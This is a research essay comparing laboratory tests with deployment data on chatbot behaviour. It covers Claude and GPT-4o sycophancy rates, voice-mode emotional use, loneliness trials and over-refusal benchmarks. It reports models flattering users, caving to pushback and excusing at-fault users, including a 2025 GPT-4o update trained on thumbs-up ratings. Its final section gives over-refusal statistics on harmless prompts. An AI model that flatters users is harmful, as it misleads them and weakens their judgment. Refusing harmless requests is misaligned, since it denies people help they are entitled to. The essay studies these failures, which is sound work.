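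### Sycophancy in Claude's guidance conversations

Anthropic looked for sycophancy in the roughly 38,000 guidance conversations in its 2026 study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of the conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

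Relationship conversations make up 12 percent of guidance conversations but, with a sycophancy rate of 25 percent, account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The other domains together average about 7 percent. Sycophantic guidance occurs in about one in 190 of the 639,000 conversations in the filtered sample. That figure excludes flattery in other kinds of conversation, such as code reviews.

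The log figures and the *ELEPHANT* figures differ in nearly every respect that matters for a comparison.

| | *ELEPHANT* | Anthropic's guidance study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as sycophantic | Validating the user, hedging, accepting premises, or clearing both sides of a conflict | Failing to push back, giving way when challenged, praising too much, or not speaking frankly |
| Unit | One reply to one message | A whole conversation |
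| Cases | Requests for advice, and sets of prompts on which affirmation is likely to be wrong | All guidance conversations in the sample |
| Comparison | Human replies, where available | None |
| Models | 11 models, tested from March to September 2025 | Claude models in use in March and April 2026 |

The same reply can be sycophantic under one definition and not under the other. Suppose a user describes a quarrel and asks whether her partner is gaslighting her. The model replies that the situation sounds painful, and that it cannot judge the partner's motives from one side of the story. Under *ELEPHANT*, that reply could count as validating and indirect. Anthropic lists overconfident verdicts on one-sided accounts as an example of sycophancy, so its grader would probably accept the reply.

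Changing the definition of sycophancy can reverse a ranking of models. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found Gemini the least sycophantic of their models and GPT-4o among the most. Gemini had ranked as more sycophantic than GPT-4o on SycEval, an earlier test that counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects.

An analyst also could not measure sycophancy in the logs just by running *ELEPHANT*'s graders on them. The graders matched the majority of human annotators on at least 83 percent of replies, which is accurate enough to detect a gap of 45 points. But a grader that mislabeled 17 percent of both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies would label 17 percent of replies sycophantic in traffic that contained no sycophancy, nearly twice the rate Anthropic measured.

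### Pushback in tests and in real conversations

Some laboratory tests apply pressure in steps. SycEval's rebuttals have four levels, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists as simple (the user merely objects), ethos (the user appeals to authority), justification (the user gives reasons) and citation (the user cites a source). In an audit of SycEval, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that the tested models gave in at every level. How often they did so also depended on details of the templates, such as whether the user named a particular answer and where the formatting instruction appeared. Such details can determine which of two models looks more sycophantic.

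Every conversation in such a test contains pushback. In Claude's logs, users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations and in 15 percent on average in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of guidance conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. When Anthropic looked for what drove the high rate in relationship conversations, frequent pushback and Claude's response to it stood out. The published figures allow a rough test of that explanation:

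relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%

other domains: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%

The extra pushback predicts a gap of about half a percentage point, but the observed rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall rate and about 18 points above the rate for the other domains.

The calculation assumes that the rates of 18 percent with pushback and 9 percent without it hold in every domain, but pushback could well have more effect in conversations about relationships. Even if Claude was sycophantic in half of the relationship conversations with pushback, the rate in the rest would have to be 18 percent, twice the pooled rate without pushback, to bring the total to 25 percent. Conversations about spirituality are further evidence against the explanation, because they had more sycophancy and less pushback than those about relationships.

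Both predictions are also higher than the overall rate of 9 percent, by more than rounding can explain. This may be because the 15 percent is a simple average across domains, so a small domain with frequent pushback counts as much as a large one.

Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between domains. One may be that Claude hears only one side of the story, which Anthropic thinks makes it harder to stay neutral when users push back. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that an absent person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Questions about a partner's motives or a spiritual experience also often lack facts that Claude can check against what it knows, unlike most questions about debt or medication. Finally, the grader may be more likely to label warm language as sycophantic, and such language is more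 common in conversations about relationships and spirituality.

The comparison between 18 and 9 percent is itself hard to interpret, because users push back mostly when the model has disagreed with them. A user whom Claude flatters from the start has nothing to object to. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, Claude flatters 76 users from its first reply, and none of them object. It begins frankly with the other 924. Of these, 160 push back, and Claude gives way to 29 of them. It stays frank with the 764 who do not object. The rate of sycophancy would then be 18 percent in conversations with pushback and 9 percent in those without, as Anthropic found. But among the conversations that began frankly, pushback would have raised the rate from zero to 18 percent.

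The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since long, heated conversations have more opportunities for both pushback and flattery. To measure the effect of pushback, researchers would have to grade Claude's replies before and after the user objects, or run the same conversation with and without the objection.

### Continuing conversations that have already gone wrong

Anthropic used a stress test to find out whether newer models were less sycophantic. It took real guidance conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback buttons below each reply. It then gave part of each conversation to a new model, which continued as though it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique Anthropic calls prefilling. Because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, the sycophancy already in the text makes further sycophancy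 more likely.

Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, also improved on guidance overall. In one conversation, a user asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer after pushback. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic had trained both new models on synthetic relationship conversations based on patterns from the logs, but it does not claim to know how much this training contributed to the improvement.

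The failure rates in this test don't measure how often the models flatter people in deployment. Anthropic had earlier used prefilling on conversations about mental health, suicide and self-harm. When it applied the technique to sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10 percent of conversations. The resulting 90 percent failure rate is ten times the prevalence of sycophancy that Anthropic later found in its guidance logs, although the two measurements covered different models and probably used different criteria.

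Every conversation in the test had already gone wrong, which is true of only a minority in ordinary use. People who press a feedback button may also differ from those who don't. The earlier replies came from older models, so a new model has to continue from flattery it might never have written. If Opus 4.6 was among the models whose failures Anthropic collected, selecting those failures would also have favored its successor.

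Sycophancy may not fall by half in deployment, because the test uses conversations that have already gone wrong and does not measure how often a model begins to flatter someone in a fresh one. If a fifth of a model's sycophantic replies come in conversations that have already gone wrong, halving the rate there would lower the overall rate by only a tenth.

### Personal history and the product interface

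Most laboratory tests send the model a message with no history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real history changes the result. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. The prompts either had no context or began with a student's full conversation history or a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model had drawn from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

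| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Knowledge of the user does not seem to be the main cause. Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain and colleagues also checked, for Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini only, whether it mattered how accurately the model could describe the student's personality, and found no significant difference. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and that instruction may have mattered more than the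 facts in the profiles.

The result was different when Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini explained political issues. Students found the explanations closer to their own views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. So knowledge of the user can influence how a model presents a subject even where it has little effect on whether the model tells users they were wrong.

Most researchers test models through a programming interface, but sycophancy rates can differ in the chat product. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same *ELEPHANT* prompts to four models through both. The table combines all four forms of social sycophancy.

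| Model | Programming interface | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek's overall reversal comes mainly from the paired conflicts, where it cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of cases through the programming interface and 43 percent in the chat product. Klem and Peters could not determine which features caused the differences. They also describe an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which simulated users held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI models. GPT-4o's overt praise was more intense through the programming interface, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference. The effect therefore seems to depend on the form of sycophancy as well as the model.

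Real users have conversation histories and often memory profiles, and those in Anthropic's study used the chat product. These conditions should make sycophancy more common in the logs than in tests without context, so for Claude, at least, they cannot explain why laboratory rates are higher. Differences in the selection of dilemmas, the definition of sycophancy and the model versions must therefore account for more than the whole observed gap.

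### How a sycophantic update passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

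OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test models on fixed prompts, generally looked good before the launch. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users received the new model while others kept the old one. Measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results and launched the update.

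The A/B test used real people and real conversations, but it measured approval, which sycophancy tends to increase. Cheng, Lee and colleagues showed this in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

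Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13 percent more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again. Yet sycophancy made people feel more in the right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined dilemmas and 25 percent in the live chats. It also made them less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined dilemmas and 10 percent in the live chats. The smaller effects in the live chats may better reflect ordinary use, because the researchers picked the imagined dilemmas from cases where the community condemned the writer and GPT-4o did not.

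The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, so the company was judging the model partly by a measure it had trained the model to improve. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

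### Measuring GPT-5 offline and in production

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports measurements of sycophancy both offline and in real traffic for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The offline test used fixed messages that resembled production traffic and could draw a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main versions of GPT-5, scored 0.052, which is 64 percent lower. In early A/B tests, graded on a random sample of replies, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

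The offline and production results agree much better than do the figures for psychosis and mania that OpenAI published two months later. The offline prompts resembled ordinary traffic, so they probably applied little more pressure than users do. The A/B test compared both models over the same period, which largely rules out a change in what people asked about as an explanation.

The agreement has limits, since OpenAI called the production figures preliminary and did not publish the prevalence itself. The offline figures are average sycophancy scores, so 0.145 does not necessarily mean that 14.5 percent of replies were sycophantic. OpenAI had also used scores of this kind to train GPT-5. If the same grader produced the scores for training, the offline test and the production sample, any form of sycophancy it fails to detect would be missing from all three.

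Cheng, Yu and colleagues used different graders and found mixed results. Their figures for writers at fault are in percentage points above the human rate.

| Measure in *ELEPHANT* | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clears both sides of a conflict | 40% | 22% |
| Validates writers who were at fault | +76 | +45 |
| Is indirect with writers who were at fault | +87 | +25 |
| Accepts the framing of writers who were at fault | +34 | +41 |
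| Accepts unsupported assumptions | 84% | 95% |

Cheng, Yu and colleagues did not test quite the same models as OpenAI. Their GPT-4o was a November 2024 version, and their GPT-5 was probably the slower "thinking" version that OpenAI offers through its API. Still, GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to comfort users or excuse them, and more likely to accept their assumptions. The system card describes OpenAI's measure only as a sycophancy score, so it is unclear whether accepting a mistaken assumption would have raised it.

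## Differences between users and study participants

People who choose a product feature may differ from people who use it because a researcher told them to. This difference may explain why the results for voice mode in ChatGPT's logs don't match those in the randomized trial.

### Voice and text in the logs and in the trial

Phang and colleagues searched for emotional content with 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five cover broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 cover specific cues, such as a user seeking comfort or the model calling the user by a pet name, and run only when a related broad theme is present. In 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, most classifiers gave a positive result 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text.

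ChatGPT had two voice modes at the time. Standard Voice Mode transcribed the user's speech, sent it to a text model and read the reply aloud. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that took in and produced audio directly. Cues were slightly more common in the standard mode, so Advanced Voice Mode's more expressive speech is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The gap may instead exist because speaking aloud draws out emotional conversation, or because people who want such conversation prefer to speak.

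The trial, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, could help to separate the two. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the 28 days and received $100. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Chance decided which of three modes they got:

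- text
- an "engaging" voice, with instructions to be spirited and to reflect the user's emotions
- a "neutral" voice, with instructions to be formal and keep emotions in check

Participants were also randomly assigned to receive daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics such as budgeting, or no prompts. The nine combinations of conditions averaged 109 people each.

Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that people assigned to voice showed more emotional cues than people assigned to text. Classifiers detected these cues in the model's messages more often in text than in either voice condition. The model showed more cues with the engaging voice than with the neutral voice, but users did not clearly respond with more of their own.

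### How self-selection could produce the gap

Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement choose voice, which raises the rate of cues in voice conversations on the platform. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose everyone has the same number of conversations, and cues appear in 20 percent of conversations with people seeking company and 1 percent of conversations with everyone else, whichever mode they use.

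| | People seeking company | Conversations with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, chosen by users | 25% | 5.75% |
| Text, chosen by users | 3% | 1.57% |
| Voice, assigned by chance | 12% | 3.28% |
| Text, assigned by chance | 12% | 3.28% |

The first figure is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1%, and the others are calculated the same way. On the platform, cues are 3.7 times as common in voice as in text, even though switching modes would not change anyone's behavior. In the trial, the gap disappears because random assignment gives both groups the same share of people seeking company.

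The same arithmetic limits how much self-selection can explain. If the mode has no effect of its own, the ratio between the two rates of cues cannot exceed the ratio between the two shares of people seeking company, which in the example is 25/3, or about 8. To account for a tenfold gap, the share of people seeking company would have to be at least ten times as high in voice conversations as in text conversations. Sorting that strong is not impossible if most people use text for work and only a few use voice at all.

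### Other explanations for the missing voice effect

Phang and colleagues inferred self-selection from the contrast between the two datasets but did not test it directly. The trial also differed from ordinary use in other ways, some of which could have hidden a real effect of voice.

Assigned topics are one possible reason. Someone asked to discuss a treasured memory will probably sound emotional in either mode, and someone given a question about budgeting probably won't. Phang and colleagues expect that assigning tasks and voices dampened emotional use, since most such use is voluntary. The participants without daily prompts better reflect how people use the chatbot when they choose their own topics. Among them, users of the engaging voice were significantly more likely to make casual conversation. This suggests that at least one kind of voice does change how people use the chatbot. Self-selection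 can't explain the difference, because participants were randomly assigned to that voice.

The voices also differed from those on the platform. The researchers added personality instructions to both voices, so no participant used Advanced Voice Mode with its default personality. They instructed the neutral voice to be distant, which should reduce the model's emotional cues. The trial therefore provides better evidence about these two voices than about the voice mode the public used.

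Nearly 70 percent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. People may need time before they confide in a machine aloud. Phang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the lower rate of cues in Advanced Voice Mode, which was new when they collected the logs. If unfamiliarity suppressed emotional conversation, the difference between voice and text should have grown over the four weeks and been larger among participants who had used voice before.

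Dropout could have undone part of the random assignment. Only 39 percent of recruits met the criteria for completion, which included answering the surveys and having at least ten conversations in the assigned mode. The nine groups ended with similar numbers, but different kinds of people may have left each one. For example, imagine that voice raised the rate of cues by half, from 20 to 30 percent among people seeking company and from 1 to 1.5 percent among others. If 12 percent of each group were seeking company, the overall rate would be 4.9 percent with voice and 3.3 percent with text. But if people seeking company were half as likely as others to complete the voice condition, their share there would fall to about 6 percent, and the overall rate would be about 3.3 percent in both modes. Such a large difference in dropout seems unlikely, but a smaller one could have hidden a smaller effect.

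Participants in the voice groups could also use text, because the platform could not prevent it. This probably reduced any difference between the voice and text groups without erasing it. The 981 participants had 31,857 conversations, or about 32 each. If someone in a voice group held only the required ten conversations by voice, and cues were three times as common in those conversations, that person's overall rate would still be about 1.6 times that of a text-only user. Mixing the modes also cannot explain why the model's cues were more common in text.

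Finally, Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers differently on the two datasets. On the platform, a classifier read each conversation in one pass. In the trial, a single positive message marked the whole conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be marked. Voice users tend to ask one question at a time, while text users combine several. The trial's method would therefore probably have inflated the rate for voice, but the researchers found no clear increase there.

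Counting by message has the opposite bias. If a user expresses a worry in one long text message, the share of messages with a cue may be 100 percent, but if they express the same worry across three short spoken messages, it may be 33 percent. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports more cues in text "when averaging across messages", and some of that difference may come from how people divide what they say into messages.

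Self-selection is still the best explanation for most of the gap, because none of these differences easily explains why cues were three to ten times as common in voice among users but not clearly more common in the trial. But the trial does not rule out a modest effect of voice. A direct test would assign some participants to a mode and let others choose. If self-selection explains the whole gap, cues should be more common in voice only among those who chose their mode.

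*Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* (Bolland, Grey and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar comparison within a single medical trial. For seven years, 36,282 women received either calcium and vitamin D or a placebo, but could also take their own supplements. Among women who took none of their own, the paper compares those assigned supplements with those assigned the placebo. Within the placebo group, it compares women who chose to take supplements with women who did not. Both comparisons cover the same period and use the same method of recording illness, so a disagreement between them is stronger evidence of self-selection.

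A developer could also compare the voice and text conversations of people who use both. This would control for stable differences between people, but not for their reasons for choosing voice or text on a particular occasion. For example, someone might type questions about a spreadsheet at work and use voice to talk about a bad day on the way home.

### Heavy users in both studies

In both the logs and the trial, a small group of users accounts for a disproportionate share of emotional conversation. To study this group on the platform, Phang and colleagues selected everyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on any day of the study, then followed their later conversations. These "power users" triggered every classifier more often than randomly chosen users of the same mode did, and they triggered some classifiers, including the one for pet names, more than twice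 as often.

Even among power users, emotional conversation was unusual. The researchers analyzed only English conversations, and about 6,000 power users held more than 80 percent of theirs in English. For most classifiers, most of these users rarely triggered the classifier. Only users in the top tenth triggered classifiers regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often, although that comparison covered only about 400 users who answered a voluntary survey.

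In the trial, most participants spent little more than the required five minutes a day, while a few spent far longer. The heaviest users also triggered the classifiers more often. When Phang and colleagues adjusted for conversation length, these users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained.

A serious effect on a small group of users may barely change the average. Suppose a new feature makes 1 percent of users lonelier by one point on a four-point scale and has no effect on anyone else. Average loneliness would rise by 0.01 points. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about half a point, a trial would need roughly 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. The OpenAI and MIT trial had about 330 people per mode. A single condition with 109 participants would have a one-in-three chance of including nobody from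 the affected 1 percent.

Researchers can get around this by deliberately recruiting heavy users and analyzing them separately. Platform data make these users easy to find, but if they are selected by their heaviest day, observation begins only after they have already used the product a great deal, as Phang and colleagues note. The data therefore exclude what happened when they first started using voice mode, including any early changes in mood or habits. People who tried voice mode, felt worse and stopped are unlikely to appear in the data.

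### Longer use and worse outcomes

Participants who used ChatGPT longer tended to finish the trial with less social contact, more emotional dependence and more problematic use, meaning signs of addiction such as preoccupation and loss of control. The researchers randomly assigned the mode and the task, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so this finding is not randomized evidence.

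Cause could run in either direction. A participant who argues with a friend during the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot does no harm. Adjusting for how sociable participants were at the start would not remove this bias, because the argument came later. Participants with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (correlation −0.09). The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

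Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for companionship seemed to make them lonelier over time. Following people for a year helps to establish which came first, but an event such as a divorce could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

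Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot avoids this problem. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the experiment had 12,365 participants, half of them in the chatbot group. Those assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

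In the OpenAI and MIT trial, by contrast, participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start. The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, so the fall in loneliness could have come from the time of year, the daily routine of a study or ordinary fluctuation, and loneliness might have fallen further without the chatbot. Phang and colleagues say they would change the design to include a group without AI.

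The choice of comparison also matters in a smaller experiment. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes 296 first-semester students who each spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen peer, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a peer reported less loneliness afterward, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. With about 100 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm from the chatbot.

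The French experiment provides the strongest evidence here that personal conversations with AI can cause loneliness. It measures the average effect of asking people to have such conversations, and many of those people would not otherwise have had them. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot for hours may respond better or worse than the participants did, and researchers cannot tell which from the average.

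### Reweighting trial results

When a trial's participants differ from a product's users in known ways, researchers can sometimes correct for the difference by reweighting, using the weighted sum that connects any test to deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when this is legitimate. They define transportability as a license to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a population where researchers can only observe. In the simplest case, the formula is:

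P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here *x* is the feature, such as voice mode, *y* is the outcome, and *z* is the type of person. The sum runs over all types. The expression do(x) means that researchers assign the feature rather than just observe who uses it. The asterisk marks the target population. The first term on the right is the outcome among people of type *z* in the trial, and the second is that type's share of the product's users.

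Suppose voice raises the rate of emotional cues from 20 to 30 percent among people seeking company and has no effect on others. In a trial where 12 percent of participants seek company, the average effect is 1.2 percentage points. If 4 percent of the product's users seek company, the average effect would be 0.4 points.

To use the formula, researchers need the trial's results for each type of person, the share of each type among users, and a definition of the types that works for both participants and users. They must also assume that people of the same type respond the same way in the trial and on the platform. That assumption fails if, for example, being paid to talk to a chatbot changes what people say to it.

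The share of each type is often hard to obtain. At the time of the study, ChatGPT did not collect its users' gender or previous experience with AI, both of which the trial recorded. A survey could fill such gaps, but the people who answer may not be typical. Phang and colleagues offered their survey only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. People who used voice on their phones and never visited the site therefore could not respond.

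Reweighting by the wrong characteristic can make an estimate worse. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes an example in which two populations have the same ages, but a measured trait depends on age differently in each. A chatbot trial could have a similar problem if it had the same share of lonely people as the platform, but its paid participants were more willing than the platform's users to admit loneliness on a questionnaire. Reweighting by the answers would then correct for a difference in loneliness that does not exist.

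Time spent with the chatbot poses a different problem, because the mode may affect how long people talk. Reweighting by minutes of use as if it were a fixed trait, like age, could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The safest characteristics for reweighting are those researchers recorded before assigning anyone to a mode.

The estimate is also less reliable when a type of person is rare in the trial but common among users. If 2 percent of 981 participants belong to a type that makes up 20 percent of users, about 20 people determine a fifth of the result. Each of them counts ten times as much as in the original average, so anything unusual about them also has ten times the effect on the estimate.

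Reweighting fails if a type of user is absent from the trial. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) shows how a reweighting formula takes some quantities from the experiment and others from the target population. Platform data can supply the missing type's share of users, but the trial has no results to multiply by that share. For example, both the log study and the trial excluded people who reported being under 18, so reweighting their results can't provide evidence about users under 18.

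Researchers can still calculate how much the missing group could change the overall rate. Suppose 5 percent of users belong to a type absent from the trial, and voice produces cues in 3.28 percent of everyone else's conversations. If all users have the same number of conversations, the overall rate could range from 3.1 percent, if the missing group's conversations never show cues, to 8.1 percent, if they always do. Narrowing that range requires either assuming that the missing people resemble some of those in the trial or running a new trial that includes them.

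### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Medicine had a similar conflict over hormone therapy for menopause, and *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives the figures. A 1998 analysis of many observational studies found that women who took combined estrogen and progestin had 34 percent less coronary heart disease than women who did not. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial of the same combination in more than 16,000 women, found that those who took the hormones had a 29 percent higher rate of the disease than those who took a placebo.

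Self-selection was an obvious possible explanation for the different results, since women who chose hormones might already have been healthier. But the researchers had also asked different questions. As the epidemiological commentary *Point* explains, the observational studies began with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the early period when the risk of a heart attack was higher, whereas the trial followed women from their first dose.

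This can reverse a result. Suppose, using invented figures, that among 1,000 women who start hormones, 20 have heart attacks in the first year and 8 in each of the next four. Among 1,000 similar women who never start, 10 have heart attacks every year. Over five years the totals are 52 and 50, so hormones look slightly harmful. A study that begins in the second year would count 32 and 40, and hormones would seem to reduce heart attacks by 20 percent.

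In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit, as if it were a series of trials. They compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, and counted outcomes from that point on. The results came much closer to those of the randomized trial. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) generalizes the approach. Before analyzing observational data, researchers describe the randomized experiment they would ideally run, then imitate it as closely as the data allow.

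*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that most participants in the Women's Health Initiative trial started therapy long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher. Later analyses suggested that the risk from therapy may differ for younger women and those closer to menopause. The trial's average result therefore may not apply to a woman who starts at 50, even though random assignment made it a sound estimate for the women who took part.

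The ChatGPT studies have the same mismatch. The voice conversations in the logs came from people who had chosen voice, some of whom had probably used it for months, while most trial participants were new to it. To make the two sources comparable, OpenAI could identify users on the day they first try voice, match them with similar users who continue with text, and compare all their conversations over the next 28 days, including those of people who give up voice after a week. The corresponding trial would give newcomers the default voice and no assigned topics, and run the classifiers in the same way. If cues still rose more among people who had chosen voice than among those assigned to it, self-selection would be a much more likely cause.

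## Refusals on trick prompts and in ordinary use

Over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request, is too rare in most conversations for testers to measure with ordinary prompts, so they use trick prompts, which are harmless requests worded to look dangerous. In August 2026, six models refused between 6 and 33 percent of the prompts in one such test. In public chat logs, one model refused only about 2 percent of the time, even though the logs include dangerous requests that a model should refuse. Trick prompts are rare in ordinary use, which could explain much of the gap. The figures also depend on what counts as a refusal, what users do after one, and whether the model or a separate filter refused the request.

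### How testers build trick prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with both a safe and an unsafe meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Another places violence in a safe context, such as a video game. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts that closely resemble the safe ones, because a model that never refused anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

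Three of the researchers labeled the replies, separating full refusals from partial ones, in which the model both declines and helps. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Without it, the figures fell to 14 and 15.6 percent. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 prompts (6.4 percent), 13 of which asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues call such prompts contrived and unlikely to come up in natural use, so few users would have noticed GPT-4's main weakness on the test.

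*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated 80,000 prompts automatically. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, such as privacy and violence, then rewrote each as five requests meant to be harmless but likely to draw a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The paper also introduced OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,000 prompts drawn from those that at least three of a group of leading models had refused. Claude 3 Opus, which was in that group, refused 9 percent of the full set and 91 percent of the hard one.

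Some of the hard prompts may deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues illustrate the accuracy of the vote with an example in which 1.8 percent of the accepted prompts are harmful. At that rate, a set of 80,000 would contain 1,440 harmful prompts, more than the entire hard subset, and several models are especially likely to reject a harmful prompt. Other prompts are debatable, such as "How can I create street art while avoiding legal consequences?"

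### Scores in August 2026

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models once on each prompt in several tests made up of harmless prompts that look harmful. A reply counted as a refusal only if two graders from other companies agreed. PHTest and FalseReject are also tests of this kind.

| Model | XSTest | PHTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
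|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 2.8% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 2.3% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

XSTest no longer distinguishes these models well, since each refused between one and seven of its 250 prompts. Even a perfect score would prove little, because a model that refused 1.2 percent of prompts like these would still have about a 5 percent chance of answering all 250.

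The grading method also affects how models compare. Many earlier tests counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". Over all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's study, some of them harmful, this method gives refusal rates of 32.8 percent for GPT-5 mini and 7 percent for Opus 5, almost a fivefold difference. The study's graders put the rates at 20.9 and 11.5 percent, less than a twofold difference. The results differ because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 tends to refuse in conversational language that the phrase list misses.

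### From a benchmark score to a rate in traffic

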